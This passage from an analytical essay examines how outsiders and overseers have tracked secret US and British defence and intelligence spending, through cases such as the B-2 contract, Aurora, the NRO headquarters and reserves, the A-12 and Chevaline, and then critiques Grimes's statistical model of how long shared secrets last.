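The companies that built these aircraft had to publish their own accounts, which investors read closely. In 1981 the trade magazine *Aviation Week* identified Northrop as the bomber's main contractor and valued the work at $21.9 billion. Northrop's shares rose 15 per cent within days, and the New York Stock Exchange halted trading until the company explained why. The Air Force resisted at first, then agreed to a short statement confirming that Northrop had the contract and that it would matter to the company's finances. A few days later Northrop reported a 30 per cent rise in quarterly sales, which it could not have explained without that statement. One executive said that people were starting to notice.

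Lockheed, which was reportedly building the stealth fighter, could hide a secret aircraft among its other business more easily than Northrop could, because its sales were more than twice as large. Neighbours in Burbank could still hear the military transports that left late at night.

The problem was worse for small companies. Global Analytics, a San Diego firm that specialised in stealth technology, planned to go public in 1983 but suddenly withdrew. A source close to the firm told the Journal that the Air Force feared what the firm's required filings would reveal. The aluminium company Alcoa later bought Global Analytics and reported its results together with those of a larger division, which hid them. According to Maroni, Representative John Dingell revealed that several other firms with special access work had not filed all the financial reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission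 required.

By 1985 Wall Street firms were hiring people with experience of secret programmes to read these accounts. Their record was mixed. David Smith, a former Air Force officer, had to raise his forecast of Northrop's 1985 profit on the bomber by 60 per cent, to $90 million, after he saw from the latest defence budget that the programme was growing. His background had not helped him forecast the company's 1984 earnings. He predicted $3.30 a share, and Wolfgang Demisch, a rival analyst with no background in secret work, predicted $3.35. Northrop earned $3.63.

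### Aurora

The Pentagon's procurement book, published in February 1985, included a line for an Air Force aircraft called "Aurora". Wilson (1985) reported in the *Washington Post* article *Pentagon Seeks Billions For 'Classified' Plane* that the line had no money for the current year, $80 million for fiscal 1986 and $2.27 billion for 1987. The Air Force would say only that Aurora was a classified programme.

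The Pentagon had printed Aurora's name, two sums and a schedule, so outsiders did not have to work out its budget by subtraction. The 28-fold increase in one year suggested that something was about to enter production, but outsiders did not know what Aurora was for. Pentagon sources told George Wilson that it might be connected to the stealth aircraft, but that much larger sums for stealth were in another secret account.

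Many readers soon guessed instead that Aurora was a very fast spy plane to replace the SR-71. *Aurora Strategic Reconnaissance*, a page on an aerospace website, explains that the Aurora line came just after the one for the TR-1, a reconnaissance aircraft. Readers had some other grounds too, since the Air Force had begun studying a successor to the SR-71 by 1979 and several contractors were designing aircraft that could fly at five times the speed of sound.

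Ben Rich, who had run Lockheed's secret aircraft division, wrote in his 1994 book *Skunk Works* that Aurora was the budget's code name for the competition that led to the B-2. This roughly fits what Wilson's sources told him at the start. But Northrop was already the bomber's main contractor in 1981, so it is odd that the Air Force would want $2.27 billion for a competition six years later. Perhaps the name outlived its first use, or Rich simplified the story. Even so, Rich had worked in the business, whereas the spy-plane theory relied heavily on the order of items in a list.

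Pentagon spokesmen had used similar reasoning to defend secrecy, telling Congress that an adversary might learn from seemingly harmless budget figures which fields of research the United States had chosen, such as sonar or lasers. The Aurora budget line partly supports them, because it revealed a large aircraft programme that nobody had announced. But it also misled people, and a foreign analyst who trusted the spy-plane theory could have wasted much effort preparing for the wrong aircraft.

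The government now handles its newest bomber differently, making public the B-21's existence, its purpose and much of its funding. In the 2027 budget the Air Force requested $2.86 billion for further development and appeared to cut the procurement account by more than $4.2 billion. Yet according to The War Zone, a defence news site, outsiders do not know the reason for the apparent cut, how many aircraft the Air Force has ordered or what each one currently costs. Without the number of aircraft, they cannot calculate a unit price from the total.

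### What the law lets Congress see

A few lawmakers are told about secret spending, but in the mid-1980s Congress began to complain that the number of special access programmes was growing and that the Pentagon was withholding information it needed. Some members suspected that officials used the label to avoid purchasing rules or hide bad management. In 1987 the House Armed Services Committee reported that the Pentagon's inspectors had never visited a quarter of the places where contractors did special access work.

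That December Congress passed a reporting law, now section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code. It required the Secretary of Defense to send the defence committees an annual report stating the total requested for special access programmes. For each programme, the report had to include a short description, its main milestones, its cost in each past year, its estimated total cost and a forecast for the next four years. A second annual report had to justify any new programme and identify existing ones that did similar work.

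These reports from the Secretary would supply nearly everything that subtraction cannot, including what the secret work is for, whether it is late and whether its costs are rising. Harrison's figures show only that an account contains $8 billion of such work.

Under rules Congress added later, the Pentagon must notify the committees and wait 30 days before it starts a special access programme, and must normally give 14 days' notice before it publishes secret information about one. But the duty to send the two annual reports ended on 31 December 2021, according to a note in the U.S. Code, under a law that also ended many other reports. Unless Congress has since restored the reports, the committees must get the same details through budget papers, hearings and their own requests. The 30-day rule is not on the list of duties that ended.

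How much the committees learn also depends on the kind of programme. The War Zone's *Special Access Programs And The Pentagon’s Ecosystem Of Secrecy* distinguishes acknowledged programmes, such as the B-21, whose existence is public, from unacknowledged ones, whose existence officials may deny. The RQ-170 drone was unacknowledged until the government disclosed it. The Secretary can also waive some of the reporting for an unacknowledged programme.

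Under section 119 the Secretary may waive the requirement to include information in a report if he decides, case by case, that including it would harm national security. He must then give that information, and his reasons, to the chairman and the senior minority member of each defence committee. The law counts three in each chamber: the Armed Services Committee, the Appropriations Committee and its defence subcommittee. That makes twelve posts, and fewer people if anyone holds two of them. In 1944 the War Department told seven members of Congress about the bomb, so the group told about a waived programme may be only slightly larger, though the law now specifies who is in it. The waiver clause does not mention the 30-day rule, so on a plain reading the full committees should still hear that a waived programme is about to start, even if they learn little else.

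Ordinary members of Congress have less access. When Maroni wrote, a member outside the four main defence committees had to apply to the relevant chairman, who made a recommendation, and the Pentagon then decided. For a few well-known programmes, including the B-2 and F-117, the Pentagon had agreed to brief any member who asked. Maroni also found that no one on the committees' staff could see every programme, although the Pentagon maintained that Congress collectively knew about all of them.

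Insiders tended to trust this system more than outsiders did. Aspin thought oversight "worked reasonably well", and some staff argued that the few people with clearance studied secret programmes more carefully than ordinary ones. GAO's *Defense Acquisition* (1992) also reported that oversight had increased. But members without access could not check any of this. Aspin and the committee's senior Republican had also argued in 1986 that the Pentagon could declassify 70 per cent of special access spending without harming security.

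### The intelligence totals

For most of the Cold War, outsiders had to guess at intelligence spending too. In *United States v. Richardson* (1974), the Supreme Court held that a taxpayer had no standing to demand the CIA's accounts, so outsiders could not get them by suing. Congress could still require publication, and it did so in 2007.

The 2007 law requires the government to publish the total that Congress appropriated for the National Intelligence Program within 30 days after the end of each fiscal year. It covers the CIA, the National Security Agency and other intelligence work for national leaders. The Pentagon publishes a separate total for the Military Intelligence Program, which supports commanders and military operations. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that no statute requires the second figure, so the Pentagon could stop releasing it.

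The latest totals come from ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations* and ExecutiveGov's *DOW Discloses $31B FY26 Military Intelligence Program Budget*. The 2027 requests come from ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026) and the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request*. (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the Defense Department has used "Department of War" as a second title since September 2025.)

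| Fiscal year | National, $ billion | Military, $ billion | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 71.7 | 27.9 | 99.6 |
| 2024 | 76.5 | 29.8 | 106.3 |
| 2025 | 73.3 | 27.8 | 101.1 |
| 2026 | 78.1 | 30.9 | 109.0 |
| 2027 (requested) | 81.9 | 50.0 | 131.9 |

Even if all $52.3 billion of the Air Force's pass-through money went to national intelligence, it would cover less than two-thirds of the $81.9 billion requested. The rest must be elsewhere in the federal budget.

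In August 2013 the *Washington Post* published parts of a $52.6 billion intelligence budget that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, had leaked. The leak is a poor test of outsiders' estimates of the total, because ODNI had been publishing the amount it requested since February 2011. The leak was valuable because it showed how the agencies divided the money and what they meant to do with it. The 9/11 Commission had recommended in 2004 that the government publish each agency's total, but the 2007 law required only the combined figure.

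Officials had long argued that disclosing even the combined figure was dangerous. As the Congressional Research Service summarised their case, a large change from one year to the next could alert hostile countries to a new programme, and any explanation of the total would lead to more damaging disclosures. The military request for 2027 is the kind of change they had in mind, at 62 per cent above the amount Congress appropriated for 2026. The department's public explanation is that the request matches the Secretary's "strategic priorities". Outsiders know that the increase is $19.1 billion, but they cannot tell whether it would pay for satellites, aircraft or software. Some of it may not be new spending, because the Pentagon can move existing programmes into the intelligence budget from other parts of defence.

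## Audits, courts and parliamentary inquiries: secret programmes that their own overseers lost sight of

In several cases between the 1970s and the 1990s, agency heads, the cabinet officers above them or legislators with security clearances lost track of a secret programme or its cost. These overseers are supposed to know more than outsiders, who have to infer secret spending from what the government publishes. In a few cases, someone deliberately withheld information from them. In others, the figures existed but nobody had added them up. Investigators had to work out which had happened.

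### The spy satellite office's new headquarters

The government did not admit until September 1992 that the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs American spy satellites, existed, and for three decades the office had no single headquarters. An Air Force group in Los Angeles and CIA and Navy groups around Washington ran separate, competing programmes. *Westfields* (Moreno, 2015), an article in the office's own journal, describes how the groups reacted when a director proposed in the 1980s to bring them together at one site. The Air Force and CIA groups each suspected a takeover by the other, and the Navy group expected to be absorbed in either case. The Senate Intelligence Committee pressed for the move anyway.

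The NRO could not buy land in its own name, so a subsidiary of the defence contractor Rockwell bought 68 acres for it in November 1990 at Westfields, a business park near Dulles airport outside Washington. The builders planted 1,500 to 2,000 trees around the edge to screen the site, and the county gave the project an environmental award. The plan grew from two towers to three in 1991 and four in 1992, with about a million square feet of space.

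On 8 August 1994 the Clinton administration declassified the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) headquarters building at the request of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. The committee held a public hearing two days later, and the printed record, *NRO Headquarters Project* (1995), includes the NRO's own cost figures.

| $ million | Spent so far | Still to spend | Estimated total | Budget |
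|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | 24.0 | 0.0 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| Construction | 89.8 | 63.2 | 153.0 | 170.7 |
| Support | 28.6 | 96.1 | 124.7 | 152.3 |
| Total | 142.4 | 159.3 | 301.7 | 347.0 |

The NRO's budget requests gave no such total. Intelligence agencies sorted their spending into new initiatives, ongoing initiatives and the "base", meant to cover what an agency already did. In the 1980s the CIA had listed an addition to its headquarters as a separate project, but the NRO put Westfields in the base. Jimmie Hill, the NRO's deputy director, explained that an initiative improved the country's ability to gather intelligence, and an office building did not.

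An agency can pay for a new building without increasing its base budget if other projects end at the same time. Suppose the base is 50 units a year, and old projects worth 5 units end just as the agency starts spending 5 units a year on the building. The base is still 50, so a committee that looks for changes sees nothing to question. Senator Howard Metzenbaum thought something similar had happened at the NRO, whose budget was so large that it could find $300 million through small savings elsewhere. He added that the office had never drawn up a separate budget for the building, even for its own use, and had trouble assembling the figures when the committee's auditors asked for them.

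### What the Senate committee already had

John Warner, the committee's vice chairman, told the hearing that newspaper reports that Congress had known nothing about the building were "simply not true". He had known that the NRO was building in northern Virginia, but he complained that nobody had properly told the committee how big the project was or what it would cost.

The committee's files give some support to both sides. In May 1992 it received the NRO's answers to two written questions. In one, the NRO estimated that the three-tower plan would cost $227.4 million for fiscal 1993 to 1995. In the other, it said a fourth tower would add $175.5 million over the same three years. The two figures add up to $402.9 million, as the NRO's director, Jeffrey Harris, pointed out at the hearing. In November 1992 NRO officials briefed the committee's staff on all four towers and gave a price of $175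 per square foot, but no total. For 1.06 million square feet, that comes to about $186 million.

By the end of 1992, a diligent staff member could have worked out a total of either $403 million or $186 million from what the NRO had supplied. The larger figure included operations and maintenance. The smaller figure left out furniture and probably most of the "support" line, since it is close to the $177 million for land and construction in the table. Both figures may have been accurate for what they covered, but neither was the cost of the project.

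James Woolsey, the Director of Central Intelligence, told the hearing that the committee's own draft audit found that the NRO had never refused to answer a question about Westfields. Warner replied that the NRO had always given narrow answers to narrow questions, and Woolsey conceded the point. The conference report on the fiscal 1991 intelligence bill had already made the NRO's purchases of land and buildings subject to the committees' prior approval. The report for fiscal 1994 required agencies to give complete details of their whole request, not only the changes from the previous year's base. The NRO put the building in the base again in its 1995 request, which is harder to excuse as old habit than the first few budgets were.

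The committee had also been slack, and its chairman, Dennis DeConcini, admitted that it should have asked more questions. Warner pointed out that the NRO had 25 or 30 people working on budgets, while the committee relied mainly on one staff member, Art Grant, who had other duties too. Roger Marsh, who managed the building project, told the senators that he had invited Grant to the site about eight times in two years and that Grant had cancelled every time, though Grant confirmed that he drove past it on his way to and from work.

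### The people above the NRO

The NRO answered to both the Director of Central Intelligence and the Secretary of Defense. Woolsey, who had become Director in February 1993, knew early on that the NRO had a building project but learned the cost only shortly before the hearing. He told the senators that he left the layout of budgets to the heads of agencies and tended to focus on programmes in trouble. He first visited the site after the committee had started asking about it, and John Deutch, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, had still not been there. According to the Los Angeles Times' *White House Kept in Dark on $310-Million Spy Office*, Leon Panetta, who had previously run the President's budget office, did not know that the four towers belonged to the government.

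Managing by exception, as Woolsey did, is reasonable for someone with many agencies to watch, but it depends on problems showing up in reports. A building that is on schedule and within its budget does not look like an exception, even if it is bigger than anyone above the agency would have approved. The agency's having two superiors may also have weakened oversight, since each could assume that the other was checking.

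The House Intelligence Committee defended the NRO. One of its members, Larry Combest, called charges of deception "absolutely erroneous", according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Panel Defends Spy Satellite Agency* (1994). Martin Faga, the director who began the project, had written 22 letters about it to congressional committees. He said he had done so deliberately, because members could not picture what billions of dollars for satellites meant but all thought they understood real estate. But DeConcini's staff searched the transcripts of every closed hearing at which Faga had appeared and found no mention of the building. Some House members thought the whole dispute came from a feud between DeConcini and Woolsey.

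Woolsey and Deutch ordered a joint review by Defense Department and CIA officials, who reported in November 1994. According to Moreno's summary, the reviewers found no intent to mislead Congress and judged the price per square foot reasonable. But they also found that the NRO had not followed the intelligence agencies' budgeting guidelines, that nobody independent had checked how much space it needed, and that the towers could hold between 500 and 1,000 more people than planned. Woolsey and Deutch had their own oversight to defend, which is a reason for caution about the finding on intent, though the rest of the report did not make them look good.

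The NRO deliberately concealed who owned the building. It maintained the story that Rockwell was the owner for almost two years after the government had acknowledged that the NRO existed. As with the *Glomar Explorer*, private ownership on paper meant local taxes, and the reviewers recommended that the government ask for a refund. The evidence that the NRO hid the cost from the Senate is much weaker. Poor bookkeeping explains most of it, although the office also avoided some awkward questions as a result.

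Congress responded quickly. The U.S. Senate debate on the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1995* (1994) records an amendment that capped spending on the complex at $310 million and held back $50 million until the executive branch finished its review. From then on, any intelligence construction project costing more than $750,000 needed its own line item.

### Billions in unspent money

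The questions about the building led the Senate committee to examine the NRO's finances more closely. In September 1995 the Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that the office had built up more than $1 billion in unspent money without Congress or the office's supervisors at the Pentagon and the CIA knowing. *Congress and the National Reconnaissance Office* (Laurie, 2001), the office's own history, shows that the real sum was larger. A survey in July 1995 put the carry-forward balances at $1.7 billion, and a further review of the records raised this to $3.7 billion, about twelve times the expected cost of the headquarters.

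The money had piled up inside the programme offices. Each had its own accounts and kept a reserve so that a late launch or technical problem would not stop its work. Satellites ran late, so the offices spent money later than planned. They also cancelled some programmes, overestimated the cost of others and set money aside for problems that never occurred. Between 1991 and 1995 they did not routinely report the balances to the comptroller at headquarters.

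Suppose three offices each keep 4 units in reserve. Each can justify its reserve, because a single failed satellite might use it all. But the three are unlikely to have failures in the same year, so one shared reserve of perhaps 6 units would protect them nearly as well as their combined 12. Only someone who can see all three accounts would notice the excess. Nobody at the NRO could see all the accounts, because the offices kept secrets from one another as well as from outsiders. This compartmentalisation was meant to limit what a spy could learn, but it also kept the comptroller from adding up all the reserves.

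A reorganisation in 1992 made this worse. The NRO replaced its Air Force, CIA and Navy programmes with directorates organised by function and began moving their staff together, but it did not merge their accounting systems, so the new managers ran one organisation with several sets of books. Outside the NRO, the committees read requests for new money, which did not necessarily show how much of the old money was left.

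NRO officials argued that satellite programmes need reserves. Congress grants money a year at a time, but a satellite takes years to build, and an office that runs short may have to stop work and pay more to restart it. The Senate committee accepted that some carry-forward was prudent. Its vice chairman, Robert Kerrey, said no funds had been lost or misspent and the programmes should still cost what the NRO had said they would.

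The committee objected to the amount, which its staff called "grossly in excess" of what the office needed for 1995. Its chairman, Arlen Specter, wondered whether NRO officials had deliberately misled Congress and even the Director of Central Intelligence. In a news release, though, the committee blamed management so bad that the NRO had not realised how much it was holding. The two explanations do not fit together well, because an office can hardly conceal a total it has never calculated. Individual programme managers may have been glad that nobody asked about their own reserves, but that would not amount to a plan to hide $3.7 billion.

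Even if the NRO hoarded the money honestly, the government could not spend it on anything else or use it to reduce the national debt while it sat in the office's accounts. Congress cut $1.2 billion from the office's budget to allow for the balances, then moved another $820 million to pay for operations in Bosnia. Together these sums are a little over half of the $3.7 billion.

In February 1996, Deutch, Woolsey's successor at the CIA, and Defense Secretary William Perry dismissed Harris and Hill (Los Angeles Times, 1996). Harris had been director only since 1994, so much of the surplus predated him, but Hill had been the deputy throughout. The new director, Keith Hall, said the balances must never again become "excessive, untrackable, and unreported to Congress". The inquiry by the Department of Defense and CIA Inspectors General, *Joint Inspection of the National Reconnaissance Office* (1996),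 appeared in July, five months after the dismissals.

The public still had no official figure. At a hearing in early 1996 (U.S. Congress, *1996 Congressional Hearings*, 1996), Specter asked Deutch why Americans should not know how much surplus money the NRO had held. Deutch replied that the number would mislead people unless they also knew the programme's size and how the surplus arose. He had a point, since $3.7 billion could be a few months' spending or several years' worth, but the public lacked that context only because the government kept it secret.

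Some officials later thought that Congress had overcorrected. Aviation Week's *Depletion of NRO's budget may have gone too far, Kaminski says* reports that Paul Kaminski, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, had doubts about the size of the cuts. Dennis Fitzgerald, then one of the NRO's leaders, argued in the journal *National Reconnaissance* that after the crisis the office lacked the flexibility to manage its programmes well. Both men belonged to the side that had lost the money. Still, an agency stripped of its reserves would plausibly cope badly with the next delay. It might have been better to let the NRO keep a smaller reserve and make it report the amount.

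### The A-12: warnings that stopped on the way up

The NRO's superiors had no total because nobody had prepared one. In the Navy's A-12 programme, people lower down had worked out that it was in trouble, but their warnings did not reach the top in time.

The A-12 was a carrier-based stealth attack aircraft that McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics were developing as a special access programme under a fixed-price contract. In April 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney reviewed the Pentagon's main aircraft programmes and told Congress that the A-12 should go ahead. A few weeks later the contractors told the Navy that they could not meet the schedule or finish the work within the contract's price ceiling.

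Chester Paul Beach, a Navy lawyer, completed an internal inquiry that November. He found that cost analysts had predicted the overrun from the contractors' reports, but managers had given their superiors more hopeful estimates. He blamed pressure to stay optimistic, which he called an "abiding cultural problem", and doubted it was unique to the Navy. Cheney cancelled the aircraft in January 1991.

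Cheney got only the optimistic estimates. The managers could partly defend their optimism, because forecasts are a matter of judgement and the contractors were still promising to recover. A fixed price also seemed to protect the government, since in theory the companies would bear any overrun. But the managers could have told Cheney about the pessimistic estimates and used these arguments to explain why they disagreed with them.

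Ordinary weapons projects have also had overly optimistic forecasts and gone wrong in much the same way. Secrecy probably made the A-12's problems harder to catch, since fewer independent analysts had the clearance to check the figures. Secrecy & Government Bulletin's *Congress Mistakenly Publishes Intelligence Budget* (1994) cites the A-12 as a case in which programme managers could withhold basic information from senior officials in their own agency.

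Secrecy had a clearer effect on the lawsuit. The Navy said the contractors had defaulted and demanded the return of about $1.35 billion. The contractors sued, arguing that the government already knew a great deal about building stealth aircraft and had failed to share it. A court would have had to examine some of the country's most closely guarded technology to test that claim. When the companies' lawyers began gathering evidence, military secrets leaked, and the government invoked its privilege to withhold state secrets.

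In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), the Supreme Court held that if secrecy prevented judges from deciding whether the contractors' defence was valid, neither side could win on that question. Each side therefore kept the money it had held when the case began. The companies settled in 2014, twenty-three years after the cancellation, by agreeing to provide about $400 million in goods and credits. The courts never established how much of the failure was the government's fault. The threat of a trial normally gives both sides of a contract a reason to keep honest records and share what they know, but that threat is weaker when they can foresee that the evidence may be too secret to use.

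### Chevaline: what Parliament did not hear

Britain's Chevaline programme was a clearer case of deliberate concealment. It was meant to improve the Polaris missiles on British submarines so that their warheads could get past the defences around Moscow. Governments of both main parties worked on it through the 1970s without telling Parliament. In January 1980 the Defence Secretary, Francis Pym, told the House of Commons that it existed and would cost about £1 billion.

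Parliament approved the money for Chevaline every year in the defence estimates, but no line named the project. MPs were in much the same position as most members of Congress who voted for "Expediting Production" during the war, except that Britain was at peace and the secret lasted through several general elections. Officials on the A-12 failed to pass bad news up to their minister, whereas ministers knew about Chevaline but Parliament, to which they were accountable, did not.

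The case for secrecy was that Soviet engineers could change their defences if they learned how the warheads were supposed to get through, and that even the news that Britain was working on the problem might prompt them to try. This was a good reason to hide the design but a weaker one to hide the cost, particularly from a few MPs sworn to secrecy, whom ministers could have told in private. Ministers also had a political motive, because Labour was deeply divided over nuclear weapons and a Labour government that admitted to an expensive upgrade would have faced a fight with its own party.

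The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending for the Commons, reported on Chevaline in 1982, the same year the improved missiles entered service. By then the committee could criticise how ministers had handled the money, but MPs could no longer decide whether to spend it.

### Programmes that senior officials had not heard of

Cheney knew that the A-12 programme existed, but in 1983 the Army's most senior generals discovered an operation that, by one account, nobody had ever told them about. The operation, code-named Yellow Fruit, provided security and counter-intelligence for secret missions in Central America. Its director had outwardly retired from the Army and opened a consulting firm, with an office among ordinary businesses about fifteen minutes' drive from the Pentagon.

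The War Zone writes that an internal audit found large discrepancies in the unit's accounts. One receipt was for $56,000 of desk calculators. The FBI investigated and the Army court-martialled several officers, but investigators never fully proved some of the wilder allegations, such as millions of dollars in Swiss banks. The Army's chief of staff, General John Wickham, and his deputy were reportedly stunned. According to a paper that the Army War College published in 1989, nobody had briefed them, but the public record is otherwise thin.

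Yellow Fruit comes closest to a unit hiding from its own superiors, but the case is ambiguous because the Army had set it up to work under deep cover, and its officers could say that staying out of sight was their job. A front company that hides a unit from foreign spies also hides it from generals. Yellow Fruit was exposed through its finances, because someone eventually had to account for the money to a person outside the unit.

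Yellow Fruit does not seem to have been a complete oddity. In October 1993, according to Secrecy & Government Bulletin, the Energy Department's inspector general reported that senior officials "may not be aware" of every special access programme under their authority. This could happen without anybody lying to them, because the department's laboratories also do secret work for other agencies, and an official might be responsible for a laboratory without having clearance for everything inside it. The bulletin also asked how easily a manager could avoid the law on reporting special access programmes by calling a project something else.

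The inspector general described a weakness in the whole system. Most of the other inquiries began only after something had come to light, such as a contractor's admission, a minister's statement or a million square feet of offices beside a commuter's route. They can explain how overseers lost track of those particular programmes, but not how often it happens, because a secret programme that ends quietly gives nobody a reason to investigate. An auditor would normally estimate that by checking a random sample from the full list of programmes, which is impossible if the officials at the top do not have a full list.

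## Statistical models: how long a secret shared by many people lasts

The U-2 and Project Azorian each stayed secret for about five and a half years, but two cases cannot show how the risk of exposure depends on the number of people involved. Grimes (2016) proposed a formula for this in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*. He wanted to test popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings, by estimating how long so many people could have kept quiet. The formula also works for real secret projects, but its estimates have to be interpreted very carefully.

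### The formula

Grimes assumes that everyone who knows a secret has the same small chance of exposing it in any given year, on purpose or by accident, and that one leak is enough to end it. The probability that the secret is out after t years is then:

L = 1 − exp(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

Here L is the probability of exposure, t is the time in years, N is the number of people who know, and p is each person's chance of exposing the secret in a year. The chance that one person stays silent for a year is 1 − p. If people act independently, the chance that all N stay silent is (1 − p)^N. Subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that somebody talks within the year.

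Grimes treats this result as the average number of exposures per year and multiplies it by t. The last step is standard Poisson statistics. If independent events happen r times on average in some period, the chance that none happens is exp(−r), or e (about 2.718) raised to the power −r.

A later paper of his, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, describes the process as "memoryless", meaning that a secret that has lasted ten years is no more likely to come out in the next year than a new one. The formula also covers only leaks from inside, so it leaves out the Soviet air defences that ended the U-2's secrecy and the burglary that led to Azorian's exposure.

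### Three scandals

To estimate p, Grimes used three secrets that insiders had exposed. The first was PRISM, a National Security Agency (NSA) surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service watched the course of syphilis in Black men in Alabama and withheld penicillin after it was known to work. Peter Buxtun exposed the study in 1972. The third was the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests, which FBI scientist Frederic Whitehurst made public in 1998.

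| Case | People counted | Years to exposure | Estimated p, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. For PRISM, an even chance over six years means an average of 0.116 exposures a year, or about 4 in a million for each of the 30,000 people involved. He used this figure, the lowest of his estimates, for his main results to be generous to the people keeping the secret.

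The head counts are also generous. The figure of 30,000 is the NSA's whole staff, and 6,700 is the number of officers in the Public Health Service in recent years. Grimes knew that far fewer people were probably aware of either secret, but a larger N makes p smaller.

### Two worked examples

For a project the size of the Manhattan Project, with 120,000 people over three years and p at 4.09 in a million, the chance that nobody exposes it in a given year is 0.612, so the chance that somebody does is 0.388. Multiplying 0.388 by three years gives 1.16, and exp(−1.16) is 0.31, so the chance of exposure over the three years is about 69 per cent.

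For a team of 200 people over one year, the same steps give a 0.08 per cent chance that the secret gets out, or roughly one in 1,200.

Both answers depend heavily on the inputs. The table below adds a group of 2,000, a rough guess at how many people on the bomb project might have understood its purpose, and repeats each calculation with the value of p from the FBI case.

| People who know | Years | Exposure if p is 4.09 per million | Exposure if p is 245 per million |
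|---|---|---|---|
| 120,000 | 3 | 69% | 95% |
| 2,000 | 3 | 2.4% | 69% |
| 200 | 1 | 0.08% | 4.7% |

Some of the error comes from the formula itself. If the chance that everyone stays silent for a year is 0.612, the chance that they stay silent for three years is 0.612 cubed, or 0.23, so the chance of exposure is 77 per cent, not 69. The figures differ because Grimes uses a probability, which can never exceed 1, as if it were a rate. Under his formula, even a secret shared by a billion people would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting a year. For the same reason, he finds that a faked moon landing known to 411,000 people would be 95 per cent likely to be exposed within 3.68 years, and a hidden cure for cancer known to 714,000 people only slightly sooner, within 3.17 years. The problem disappears for small groups.

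### The mistake readers found

Three days after the paper appeared, a reader posting as nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, pointed out a different error. Grimes had also drawn curves for groups that shrink as members die or leave. Some of these curves fell over time, which would mean that an exposed secret could become secret again.

Suppose 1,000 people know a secret for a year and then all but 100 of them die. The chance of exposure by the end of the first year is about 0.4 per cent. The original formula applies the final head count to the whole period, so its estimate falls to 0.1 per cent after three years. The right method adds up the risk year by year and gives 0.5 per cent.

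Grimes accepted the point the same morning. In March, *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced the multiplication by t with an integral, which adds up the changing risk over time. This does not affect his results for groups of constant size or the two worked examples above.

By then, other readers had raised what they saw as a larger problem. Martin Robbins argued in the same discussion that, without the faulty part, the paper was just a standard probability curve with a number from three cases plugged into it, and that one of the three estimates was more than 50 times the others. The economist Richard Tol thought three observations were too few to support any conclusion. The paper's editor, Chris Bauch, replied that three estimates were better than none. His point is fair for a first attempt, but a value of p that could be 60 times too low is little help in judging a particular project.

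### Who knows, and what counts as a leak

Grimes writes that only people with adequate knowledge of a deception should count towards N. Most of the 120,000 workers on the bomb did not know what they were making, so by that rule the 69 per cent is far too high. The table's 2.4 per cent for 2,000 people is also unreliable, because he calculated p by dividing the risk among whole staffs. If only 1,000 people at the NSA knew about PRISM, each of them was 30 times as likely to expose it as he estimated. His p therefore understates the risk for a small group who all know the secret. If p is 30 times higher, 200 people would have a 2.4 per cent chance of exposure in a year instead of 0.08 per cent.

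The bomb project does not fit the assumption that any leak ends a secret. The Manhattan District handled more than 1,500 leak cases, none of which made the bomb public. The rate was about one case per 240 people per year, a thousand times Grimes's p. Representative Engel heard a roughly accurate rumour and did not believe it, while Soviet intelligence got much better information and kept quiet. So p can only mean the chance of a leak that outsiders both believe and publish, which depends on the listeners as well as the person talking.

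Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, shows that the same is true of Grimes's own cases. Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, alleged in 2006 that it was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also raised the alarm. Little changed until Snowden produced documents. Buxtun tried repeatedly to expose the Tuskegee study before he succeeded, although its doctors had been publishing their results in medical journals all along. (Hagen also cites disputed confessions to the killing of President Kennedy, which are weaker evidence because nobody has established that there was a secret to confess.)

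People on the same project don't decide independently whether to talk, because they share managers, fears and often opinions of the project. Suppose half of all large projects have staff who would never talk, and the other half have staff who are twice as likely to talk as Grimes assumed. The average likelihood of talking is unchanged, but the chance of exposure for 120,000 people over three years drops from 69 per cent to 42 per cent. Dependence can also make exposure more likely, because one disclosure may encourage others. Azorian came out in full within weeks of the first sketchy newspaper report.

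### The secrets nobody counted

All three of Grimes's cases are secrets that came out. Nobody can include the ones that are still secret, so any estimate based on known cases will tend to overstate how often secrets come out.

A historian who knows only about the secret programmes that were exposed will overestimate the rate of exposure. Suppose a government runs 100 secret programmes. Ten are exposed after six years each, and the other 90 are still secret after 20 years. The historian will count ten exposures in 60 programme-years, or one every six. The full list gives ten exposures in 1,860 programme-years, or one every 186, so the historian's rate is 31 times too high.

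Grimes acknowledged this possible bias but thought his generous assumptions elsewhere more than made up for it. He also noted that even small conspiracies such as Watergate had come out quickly, but Watergate is well known because it came out. His large head counts lower p, while the selection of cases raises it. Nobody knows the size of either effect, so there is no good reason to think they cancel out.

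How long a secret lasted also depends partly on when it is taken to have begun. Grimes counted the Tuskegee secret from 1947 because he judged that withholding penicillin had made the study unethical by then. Hagen objects that the doctors had been deceiving their patients since 1932, so the secret lasted 40 years. Using 40 years lowers p for Tuskegee from 4.2 to 2.6 in a million, and the figure for the large project from 69 to 55 per cent.

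Hagen goes further and argues that a 40-year secret among 6,700 people refutes Grimes. This isn't quite a refutation, because Grimes's own formula gives such a secret about a one in three chance of lasting that long. But Hagen is right to object to Grimes's claim that secrets shared by 1,000 or more people "quickly become untenable". With Grimes's preferred p, a constant group of 1,000 would have a 4 per cent chance of exposure in ten years, and the chance would take about 170 years to reach 50 per cent. Grimes gets stricter limits on group size because he calculates how many people can share a secret while keeping the risk of exposure below 5 per cent.

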